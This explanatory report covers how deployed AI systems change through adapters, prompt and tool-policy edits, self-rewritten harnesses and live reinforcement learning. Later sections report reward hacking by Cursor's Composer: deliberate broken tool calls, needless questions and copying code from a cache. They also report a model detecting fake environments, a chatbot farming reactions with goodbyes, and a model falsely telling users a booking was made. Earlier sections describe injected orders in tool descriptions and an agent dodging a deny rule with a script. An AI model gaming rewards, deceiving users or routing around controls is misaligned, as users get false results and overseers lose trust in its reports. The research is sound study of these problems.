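Fallah and colleagues tested this on a Qwen model with eight billion weights. The model had to follow several rules in its system prompt while an attacker, also a language model, had up to three attempts to make it break them and learned from its failures. Without further training, the model resisted in 27.2% of scenarios. Two standard reinforcement-learning methods raised that to 43.9% and 49.0%, and self-distillation raised it to 75.2%. Giving the model feedback from earlier attacks in its context worked far less well than self-distillation. In self-distillation, a slowly changing copy of the model sees the grader's written feedback, and the adapter trains to match that copy's predictions. Written feedback contains more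 information than a pass or fail, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

The 75.2% includes scenarios the model had already trained on. On scenarios it had not yet reached, the average was 61.2%, more than double the starting point. The test for forgetting covered only earlier attack scenarios, so it can't rule out damage to unrelated skills such as coding.

Reusing examples helped up to a point. With one of the standard methods, the final success rate rose from 31.2% when each example was kept for one update to 43.9% when it was kept for 25. At 50 updates, training collapsed because the old examples recorded what a much earlier version of the adapter had done, and the method can correct for only a limited difference between versions. Self-distillation still worked at 50 updates.

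### Why an adapter fits only one model

In a simplified example, a matrix contains a single number. That number is 2 in the old core model, but the customer's task needs 3, so training produces an adapter that adds 1. The developer then releases a better core model in which the number is 2.8. The old adapter still adds 1, giving 3.8, which is further from 3 than the new model's 2.8 without the adapter. In a real model, the input x also changes because the earlier layers that produce it have new weights, so the patterns that A measures in x may no longer mean the same thing.

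Chen and colleagues tested personal adapters that predict which of 15 tags a user would give a film. They copied each user's adapter from Qwen3-4B to a later version with the same structure but different weights. The adapters loaded without errors, but average accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.6%, and results got worse for 18 of the 19 users. On the later version, the adapters gave wrong answers to 23% of the questions they had answered correctly on the original.

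An old adapter usually remains somewhat useful after the core model changes. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) continued training a Llama model on biomedical papers, then product reviews, computer science papers and news. At every stage, the old adapter did worse than it had on the original model but better than no adapter. Of the updated versions, it did best on the last, which had the most extra training, perhaps because news resembles the original training data. The amount of extra training is therefore a poor guide to how much an adapter's performance will drop.

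An adapter trained on one generation of a model may not load on the next. Qwen3.5-2B has 24 layers, down from 28 in Qwen3-1.7B, uses a different type of attention in three quarters of them, and has a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens, up from about 152,000. Many of the old adapter's matrices therefore have no corresponding weights in the new model.

### Apple's rules for adapters

Apple includes a language model in the operating systems of its phones, tablets and computers, and with version 26 it let app developers train LoRA adapters for that model. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, each version of the training toolkit contains model files for a specific range of operating-system versions, and a developer whose users are spread across several ranges must train an adapter for each. An adapter takes up about 160 megabytes, so Apple recommends keeping them all on a server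 and letting each device download the compatible one. An app that runs without a compatible adapter gets an error, which prevents the kind of silent accuracy loss seen in the Qwen test.

Chen and colleagues count at least three changes to Apple's model between mid-2025 and June 2026. Retraining an adapter takes 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and more than 5,000 for a complex one. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, and Apple tells developers to evaluate each adapter for safety. Given these demands, Apple suggests trying better prompts or tools before training an adapter.

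On the newest systems, developers can't retrain their adapters at all. According to Apple's page, toolkit version 26.0.0 is the last and does not work with version 27 of the operating systems. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer who asked about an update was told that Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27, but was given no reason. At its 2026 developer conference, Apple announced an overhauled on-device model and opened its software framework to other language models, including ones that run on the device. A developer who still needs custom weights could supply a separate model that way, but could no longer just add a small file to a model that every device already has.

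### Moving an adapter to a new core model

The most reliable solution is to train a new adapter on the original data, but this takes a lot of computing time when there are many adapters. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a provider with 2,000 adapters that each take four hours to train would need 8,000 processor-hours for every new core model. The original data may also be gone, especially if it was private.

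*Heirloom* gets around the missing data by using the old model as a teacher. In the film-tagging task, the phone keeps the film descriptions but not the tags the user chose. When a new core model arrives, the old model and its personal adapter assign a probability to each of the 15 tags for every stored description. The phone saves those probabilities, unloads the old model, and trains an adapter for the new model to reproduce them. Training starts from the vendor's general adapter for film tagging.

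| Film-tagging accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | Qwen3-4B to its later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model with personal adapter | 54.3% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 58.9% |
| New model with the vendor's general adapter | 38.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% | 44.5% |
| New model with *Heirloom* | 56.2% | 59.5% | 56.7% | 58.1% |
| New model retrained on the user's own tags | 56.7% | 61.2% | 57.2% | 58.3% |

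*Heirloom* kept average accuracy about the same in all four cases, but users would still notice changes, because 13% to 15% of the answers that were right before the upgrade were wrong afterwards. New correct answers offset these losses in the average. On a second task, writing headlines in a user's style, retraining on the user's own headlines worked better. One film-tagging transfer took 38 minutes on a phone and used 20% of its battery.

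Converting the old adapter's weights directly would avoid this training. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) does this by mathematically aligning the two models' matrices, and reports success across the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families without any training data. Chen and colleagues got a much worse result with a different conversion method, LoRASuite, on the Phi upgrade. The converted adapter scored 8.9%, while the new model scored 26.3% without an adapter. Their implementation may be partly responsible for the low score, because LoRASuite's published code did not support those models and they had to write their own version.

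A compromise is to start new training from the old adapter, as *GRAFT* (2026) does across different models. Xu and colleagues start from a weighted mix of the old adapter and the change in the core model. On a test of sorting news posts by topic, accuracy was 35.6% when both had full weight and 77.2% when the weights were adjusted. Their full method restored an adapter to the required quality up to 8.9 times as fast as the alternatives. When Chen and colleagues moved to the later version of Qwen3-4B, however, starting from the old adapter lowered accuracy by 1.0 point for retraining and 5.1 points for *Heirloom*. They were comparing it with starting from a general adapter that already fitted the new model, which may explain the disagreement.

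A developer who plans to use the old model as a teacher has to keep it until the transfer is finished. On a phone, that means the operating system can't delete the old core model as soon as the new one arrives.

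## How do changes to prompts and tool policies alter what an agent does?

A developer can replace the core model and keep the same system prompt and tool policy. Editing the prompt or the policy can change what an agent does on its next request, but some edits only add instructions the model may not follow, while others set limits that the harness enforces.

### The parts of a tool policy

Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that Anthropic's software builds a system prompt for Claude containing a definition of each tool, followed by the operator's own instructions. Claude can only choose a tool that its prompt describes, so if the operator removes a definition, Claude can no longer choose that tool.

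The description in each tool's definition affects when the model uses that tool. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the model by default decides on every turn whether to call a tool or answer directly. It calls a tool when the request matches the tool's description and the answer isn't already in the context. Anthropic therefore advises developers to write extremely detailed descriptions. The system prompt can also make the model more or less likely to use tools.

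Permission rules work differently, because the harness applies them after the model issues a tool call. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require asking the user, then allow rules, and applies the first match. As Anthropic explains, an ask rule therefore still makes Claude Code ask the user when a more specific allow rule covers the same call. Operators can also add hooks, small programs that run before each call. A hook can block a call, but it can't override a deny or ask rule.

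The operator also sets how much the model reasons before it acts. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, ran the open model GPT-OSS-120B on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps. The model had 128 attempts at each of the hardest tasks. It solved 82.5% of these tasks at least once with medium reasoning and 92.1% with high reasoning. But more reasoning takes more time. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, found that GPT-5.4 exceeded the time limit on more attempts at its highest reasoning setting, and these attempts counted as failures.

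Some systems route requests between models, for example by sending short questions to a cheap model and difficult ones to a larger one. Changing the routing rule can give users a different model even though the developer has not updated either model.

| Part | How it takes effect | Can the model fail to follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools offered | Definitions in the context | No; it can't use a tool that the harness doesn't provide |
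| Tool descriptions and advice in the system prompt | Text in the context | Yes |
| Permission rules | The harness checks each call before running it | No, but it may find an action that no rule covers |
| Default reasoning | A setting that accompanies each request | Partly; the level is a guide, but a token limit is firm |
| Routing | Software picks the model before the model sees the request | No |

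### Changing one description and one permission

Suppose an agent looks after a company's shared folder. It may read files freely but must ask before deleting one. A user mentions that the folder is nearly full. The agent reads the file list, picks a file of last year's exports and calls its deletion tool, which has the description "Permanently deletes a file." The harness applies the rule about asking and pauses the call. The user approves, and the tool deletes the file.

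Say the model calls the tool in 40% of such conversations and users approve 90% of the calls. The agent then deletes something in 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of conversations. (These figures are invented.)

The operator now adds a sentence to the description: "Use only when the user has named the file." The model then usually lists the old exports and asks which ones to remove. Its calls fall to 10% of conversations and deletions to 9%. But the new sentence doesn't prevent the model from trying to delete a file that nobody named, and only the ask rule can then stop the deletion.

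Next, the operator restores the old description and changes the permission instead. If the rule becomes "allow", the model behaves as it did at the start, but every call runs without prompting the user, so deletions rise to 40%. If the rule becomes "deny", the tool deletes nothing, however often the model tries to use it.

A deny rule's effect also depends on how broad it is. In Claude Code, a rule that names a whole tool removes that tool from the model's context. A narrower rule, such as one against rm, the shell command that deletes files, leaves the shell available and blocks only matching calls. The model might then delete the file with a short Python script instead.

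A sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces, can close that gap. According to the University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code, permission rules run inside the Claude Code program, while the sandbox covers shell commands and every program they start. A sandbox that forbids changes to the folder therefore also stops the Python script from changing it.

Ask rules depend on people paying attention. Course slides from UT Austin warn about prompt fatigue, which sets in when an agent asks for approval too often. A new tool description could lead to this fatigue by making the model try to delete more files. Once users approve every request out of habit, an ask rule protects them no better than an allow rule.

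### Tools that someone else can change

Operators often connect an agent to tools that another company runs, commonly through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to outside services. When the agent connects, the service sends a list of its tools, and their descriptions go into the model's context. That company can rewrite the descriptions at any time, so the agent's behaviour can change even when the operator hasn't released an update.

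For example, the folder agent might use a storage company's archiving tool, which the operator lets it run without approval because the tool only moves files. If the company rewrites the tool's description to recommend archiving anything over a month old, the agent will probably archive more. The company could instead change the tool's code so that it deletes archived files after 30 days. The model would read the same description as before, and the permission rule would still let the tool run without approval because the rule identifies the tool by name. A malicious supplier could also hide instructions in the description, such as an order to read a password file first.

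An operator can save a copy of each approved tool description and block the tool if the description changes. This check won't detect changes to the tool's code. To prevent those, the operator has to run a fixed copy of the code, which isn't possible when the tool exists only on the supplier's servers.

### The Grok incidents of May and July 2025

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, twice caused a scandal in 2025 because of changes outside its weights. On May 14, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes. xAI did not say how long the change was live, but news reports indicated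 the replies stopped within hours.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised on July 12 and blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. The update was live for 16 hours and restored old instructions, including one to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and another to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. When users posted extremist views, Grok echoed them. xAI said it had removed the old code and restructured the system, and promised to publish the bot's new prompt.

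The May safeguards mainly covered people editing the prompt, but in July the instructions arrived through a code update. To catch such a change, a reviewer would have to check the full context the model receives as well as the prompt file.

### How GEPA rewrites prompts

People wrote the instructions in these examples, but software can also search for better ones. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, present a method that improves the prompts of a system whose weights stay fixed. The developer supplies example tasks and a way to score the answers, and GEPA sets some of the tasks aside for comparing prompts. It then repeats these steps:

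1. Pick one of the prompts found so far and run the system on a few tasks.
2. Collect the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message.
3. Ask a language model to work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks. If the score doesn't improve, discard it.
5. Otherwise, test it on all the tasks set aside for comparison and add it to the pool.

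When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the comparison tasks.

In step 1, GEPA can pick a prompt that doesn't have the highest average. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1 and 2, prompt B solves only task 3, and prompt C solves only task 1. GEPA drops C, because A does at least as well on every task and better on one. It keeps B, which may contain a lesson that A lacks. A is best on two tasks and B on one, so GEPA picks A two thirds of the time and B one third. On four benchmarks, choosing prompts this way raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the search always built on the best prompt so far.

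One of the systems answers questions that need facts from several documents. Its original prompt for the second search told the model to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's version tells the model to look for what is still missing and not to rephrase the question. For instance, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

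Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that trains weights, on a Qwen model with eight billion parameters.

| Test | Original prompts | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
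| PUPA (getting outside help without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GRPO used 24,000 attempts on each benchmark, while GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. GEPA learns more from each attempt because it uses written feedback, as self-distillation does. But GRPO might have matched GEPA with more training, since other projects have used hundreds of thousands of attempts. GRPO was already ahead on AIME-2025, although that test has only 30 problems. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen also raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

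Agrawal and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, for a prompt that would make a model worse without contradicting the task. The prompt they found added trivia to the instructions, such as the fact that honey never spoils. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the answer placeholder instead of an answer. A reviewer would probably have thought the prompt odd but harmless.

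### Rewriting the tools and the harness

In 2026 researchers extended this kind of search to the code around the model. The term "harness engineering" came into use only that February, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examines the source code of eleven coding agents.

In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent rewrite an entire harness. After each trial, their system saves the harness code, its scores and a full log of what the model did, and the coding agent searches these files before it writes another version. On a text-classification task, the best harness reached 56.7% accuracy when the coding agent could read the logs, but only 41.3% when it had just the code and scores. Adding summaries of the logs to the code and scores didn't help, as the best harness then reached 38.7%.

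Lin and colleagues started with a coding agent that had only a shell and let a model edit the agent's system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, memory and other parts. The model could not change the scoring software or raise its own reasoning level. Ten rounds of edits raised GPT-5.4's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0%. Lin and colleagues then added the new parts to the original agent one at a time.

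| Version of the agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% |
| New memory only | 75.3% |
| New tools only | 73.0% |
| New middleware only (code that runs between the model's steps) | 71.9% |
| New system prompt only | 67.4% |
| All changes together | 77.0% |

Used alone, the new system prompt made the agent worse because its rules depended on the other new parts. The gains from individual parts didn't simply add up. Several parts included instructions for the agent to check its work, so combining them all made it waste steps on repeated checks.

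In these experiments one agent could improve another's harness, but in *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each model improve its own. The changes addressed each model's own weaknesses. For Qwen3.5, they included checking in advance that the necessary software was installed and not repeating a command that had failed. MiniMax M2.5's score rose from 40.5% to 61.9% on tasks whose logs it never saw. The second figure is probably too high, because the system also used scores on those tasks to decide which edits to keep.

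### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

Lee and colleagues also tried their method on Terminal-Bench 2. With Claude Opus 4.6, their harness solved 76.4% of the tasks, compared with 74.7% for a hand-built harness that the search started from and 81.8% reported for the best agent using that model. But like Lin and colleagues, they used the same 89 tasks to search for the harness and to score it.

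In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested an improved harness on tasks that had not been used to develop it. They improved the harness on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. Across three models, the average success rate was 63.2% both before and after the changes. They also compared the improved harness with repeated attempts using the same amount of computing. Without automatic tests for guidance, the improved harness solved 67.4% of all the tasks, while the original harness solved 72.3% when the model tried each task five times and chose its best answer.

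Wang and colleagues used a reduced version of Lin and colleagues' method, with half as many rounds, so the full method might do better. But Lin and colleagues' own results suggest it wouldn't do much better on new work. When they moved their finished harness to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, the success rate rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, though the agent used 12% fewer tokens.

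Other evidence is more favourable. *TTHE* (2026) reports that revising the harness during a test raised the score on BIRD, a set of database questions, from 12% to 50% in one run. Voting among answers from a similar number of attempts scored lower. Wang and colleagues found large gains in unfamiliar video games, where the agent can adapt to one game at a time and gets detailed feedback. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with no instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could update its memory and 77.5 when it could also write skills and tools.

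A better harness helps most when the old one was keeping the model from information it needed. Kim and colleagues give the example of a question that depends on who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the page about the producer in 128 attempts. The improved harness instead searched for the connecting link it had identified in the first search. It reached the page 125 times, and the model answered correctly 122 times. When the model already has all the information, a better harness mostly makes it more consistent. Out of 100 questions about criminal charges, the model answered 53 correctly at least once in 64 attempts with the original harness, and 56 with the improved one.

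### Forgetting when the weights don't change

Edits that help with some tasks can break others. *Harness Continual Learning*, the August 2026 paper that requires an update to preserve reliable behaviour, calls this harness-level forgetting. In *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026), a revised harness handled five more chip-checking tasks, but it failed all five attempts at another task and got worse at two more. The model making the edits may not anticipate this. When Lin and colleagues required their model to make a prediction with every edit, it predicted 51% of the tasks its edits fixed but only 11% of those they broke.

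*Harness Continual Learning* addresses the problem with a gate. It divides the harness into the rules for interpreting a task, the memory, the tools and skills, and a router that selects what goes into the context. After each task, a model proposes changes to these parts, but the agent keeps using the old harness until the new one passes three checks:

- It improves performance on the current task by at least a set amount.
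- D ≤ B, where D is the number of saved earlier tasks that the old harness solves and the new one fails, and B is the limit the developer allows.
- Its outputs and tool calls are valid.

Suppose the old harness solves 60 of 80 saved tasks, and the new one solves 62 but fails three of the original 60. Then D = 3, so a developer who sets B at 0 rejects the update even though the total rose.

The researchers tested the gate on ALFWorld's household tasks with a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model. They measured forgetting as the average drop from the best score on each earlier type of task.

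| Method | Final success | Forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed harness | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| MemRL, which updates only memory | 60.7% | 1.8 |
| Gate with B = 0 | 61.7% | 2.6 |
| Gate with no limit on B | 63.0% | 10.9 |

The lead over MemRL is small for a test of 134 attempts, and MemRL did much better on tasks that involve cooling an object. The effect of the limit on losses is clearer. Removing it raised the final score slightly but quadrupled forgetting. In a separate test on reading and mathematics, allowing one loss gave the best final score, 63.5%, compared with 61.3% when no losses were allowed and 60.1% with no limit.

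The model that proposes the changes can be stronger than the one that uses them. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) treats writing a useful update and benefiting from it as separate abilities. In *Harness Continual Learning*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 35.1% when it wrote its own updates and 45.8% when a 27-billion-parameter model wrote them. Response times hardly changed because the larger model worked only on the updates. Using the larger model to plan every request gave a similar score, 44.8%, but took four times as long.

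Even a limit of zero did not eliminate forgetting. The gate checks only a sample of earlier tasks, so an update can pass and still break a task outside that sample.

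## How does reinforcement learning from live use work?

Live reinforcement learning changes the core model's weights, unlike saved notes, new prompts and harness edits. It trains a model on rewards computed from how real users respond to it while it is in service. The best-documented example is Cursor, whose coding model Composer can get new weights several times a day. SpaceX has since bought the company, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. The product is now called Grok Build but keeps its agent harness, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor's published accounts of the method all use the old name.

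### Rewarding a good suggestion

Cursor first used live reinforcement learning on Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion and keeps typing to ignore it. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes the next edit can't be predicted from the code, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing.

GitHub Copilot had handled this with a separate filter, which hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted the model itself to stop producing bad suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose the model should show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is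 p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted gives an average reward of 0.15, compared with −0.15 for one with a 10% chance, so the model does better to show the first but not the second.

Policy-gradient methods use such rewards to train the model. The model chooses its actions partly at random, and the training software records the reward for each one. It then adjusts the weights so that actions with high rewards become more likely and actions with low rewards become less likely. Nobody has to supply the correct answer. In symbols:

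∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) · ∇ log π_θ(a | s)]

J is the average reward and θ is the model's weights. R(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the model takes that action. ∇ gives the direction in which to move the weights to increase a quantity fastest, and E is an average over actions that the model itself takes. Each example therefore moves the weights to make an action more likely if its reward was positive and less likely if it was negative, and larger rewards move them further.

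The Tab model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before but saw fewer they didn't want. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 25, so the number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 75 to about 54.

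### Comparing several attempts at one task

A reward is hard to interpret without something to compare it with, because a mediocre answer to an easy request can earn more than an excellent answer to a hard one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method that competed with GEPA's prompt rewriting, solves this by having the model attempt each task several times. It replaces the reward in the formula with an advantage, which is an attempt's reward minus the mean of its group:

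Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G)/G

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i and G is the number of attempts. If one of four attempts earns 1 and the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor leaves this step out because it magnifies trivial differences. Suppose three attempts earn 1.00 and the fourth earns 0.99 because its code is slightly untidy. After the division, the fourth attempt has an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had failed completely and earned 0.

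Composer gets its main training from groups of attempts at the same task in simulated coding environments, where the software can restart the task repeatedly. In live use, a user makes a request, gets one response and reacts once, so there is no group to average over, as RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) points out. RLinf, a project that develops training software, built an open version of the Tab method that uses each reward directly and limits how far one update can move the model. It raised a small Qwen model's score for completing code from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, ahead of a model with about 20 times as many weights. But RLinf didn't have enough real users, so another language model judged the completions, and the small model may partly have learned to produce what that judge scores highly.

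Simulated users are one way to restore the groups of conversations that GRPO needs. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a model to play the user, freezes it, and has an agent hold several conversations with it about each task. In the post about Composer, Jackson and colleagues object that a simulated user always differs somewhat from a real one, and that people are much harder to simulate than computers. They don't give the formula for their own live training, but they say that its signal is noisy and that it needs large batches to make progress.

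### Why old data makes training less reliable

On-policy data comes from the same version of the model that is being trained. The policy-gradient formula needs such data because it averages over the current model's own actions. After the first update, the stored examples are no longer on-policy because they came from an earlier version.

A developer can partly correct for this by weighting each old example by the new model's probability of taking that action divided by the old model's. If the old model took an action 1% of the time and the new one takes it 50% of the time, each old example of that action counts 50 times. A few lucky or unlucky examples can then dominate the update. Limiting the weights keeps training steadier but makes the correction less accurate.

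Training on old data can also push a useful change too far. Suppose Monday's data shows that the model asks too few questions. An update corrects this, but further training on Monday's data keeps pushing the model to ask more. Only new data can show that users now find the questions annoying. Jackson and colleagues cite this kind of over-optimisation as a reason to avoid old data. Fallah and colleagues saw training collapse when they reused each example for 50 updates.

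The developer has to release each new version to users to see how it behaves, so collecting fresh data requires fast deployment. For Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day, Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step.

Even simulated training involves some delay. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that runs the model during Composer's training, says a simulated session can last 5 to 10 minutes or longer. If the trainer waited for every session to finish, half the processors would sit idle. Cursor therefore keeps training while sessions are running, and Dzhulgakov estimates that the outdated data reduces learning by a few percent, much less than the idle processors would. To limit the delay, Cursor can load new weights partway through a session. It sends only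 the differences from the previous version, which take up a few gigabytes for a model with about a trillion weights.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor applied live training to Composer, its much larger coding agent, in a process that Jackson and colleagues described on March 26, 2026:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current checkpoint.
2. Its software turns their responses into rewards.
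3. The trainer calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its evaluations to look for regressions. These include CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours, so almost all the data comes from the model being trained. This works because users usually respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for hours, making feedback less frequent but more informative because users will judge a finished result.

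Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and response latency fell by 10.3%.

The post gives no sample sizes, margins of error or test duration. It also leaves unclear how long an edit had to survive to count, how Cursor recognised dissatisfaction, and whether the percentages are relative changes. These details matter for effects this small. Suppose users had kept half of all edits before the update, and a relative gain of 2.28% raised that to 51.1%. With a million independent edits in each group, the margin of error would be about 0.14 percentage points, so chance could not explain the gain. With 10,000 in each group, it would be 1.4 points, which is more than the gain itself. The improvements are probably real, because Cursor has enough users to run the larger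 test, but outsiders can't check them.

Composer is an extreme case of updating in layers, because Cursor also updates the product's own weights on the fast schedule. Cursor's changes to Composer 2 don't affect the open model underneath, the Kimi K2.5 checkpoint that Moonshot published. But the name "Composer 1.5" covers more than one set of weights, so a programmer could use two different models under that name on the same day.

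### How Composer cheated

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues report two cases in Composer's live training.

In the first, Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to avoid the negative reward for failing by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as negative.

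In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. The model received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

The table uses invented numbers to show why each trick increased the model's reward. A success scores 1 and a failure scores −1, so a task with a 20% chance of success scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. Cursor hasn't published its new reward for questions, so the table uses an assumed fixed penalty of 0.3 per question.

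| Situation | What the model does | Average reward before the fix | Average reward after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, 20% chance of success | Makes a real attempt | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Hard task, 20% chance of success | Issues a broken tool call | 0, because Cursor discards the example | −1 |
| Clear request, 40% chance of a good edit | Edits the code | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Clear request, 40% chance of a good edit | Asks a question | 0 | −0.3 |
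| Ambiguous request, 10% chance of a good edit | Edits the code | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Ambiguous request, 10% chance of a good edit | Asks a question | 0 | −0.3 |

The model learned to make broken tool calls even though Cursor threw away the examples that contained them. Those examples had no effect on the weights, but each honest attempt that failed made honest attempts at similar tasks less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, the broken call became more likely without ever earning a positive reward. Jackson and colleagues call the broken calls deliberate, but this process doesn't require the model to plan anything.

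The fix for questions was harder because some questions are useful. With the assumed penalty of 0.3, the model does better to edit when the request is clear and to ask when it is ambiguous. A penalty of 1 would stop it from asking even when it had little idea what the user wanted. Cursor's original reward was also worse than the one in the table, which favors editing over asking once an edit is more likely than not to succeed. Under the original reward, the incentive to avoid editing never reversed, because of a quirk that Jackson and colleagues don't explain. Without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply.

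### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, because it can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects data and calculates rewards. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users complain when they don't get working code, so each attempted hack works like a bug report. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2, gives another reason to train on real use. He says in the Sequoia Capital interview that the model can sometimes detect when an environment is fake, and then tries tricks it has learned for earning rewards there.

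The argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, a condition that Jackson and colleagues state themselves. The reward failed to do this in both of Composer's hacks. Users may well have been annoyed by a broken tool call, but Cursor discarded the example along with any sign of their annoyance. Monitoring caught the needless questions, and it works in simulations too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a simulated task in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. The model recovered part of the missing code from a leftover cache file instead of working it out. Cursor found this with its monitoring tools, without any users.

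Real users can also reward a hack. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model for Meta's chatbot to earn more heart reactions, which users give to about one message in a thousand. They first trained a separate model on past conversations to predict which responses would get a heart, then used its predictions, rather than live reactions, as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested two versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

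| Weight on heart reactions | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye. In some conversations it said goodbye in every turn, although the user hadn't tried to leave. Heart reactions still rose, and an A/B test that measured only those would have favoured the worst version. Han and colleagues found the goodbyes by reading the responses. They also published the margins of error that Cursor left out. Hearts are so rare that, even with a million prompts in each group, the true value of the measured 9.7% gain could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. OpenAI had problems in 2025 with a reward based on thumbs-up ratings.

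Earlier experiments with simulated users produced much more harmful behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one scenario, simulated users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. The users gave bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to tell them it had made the booking.

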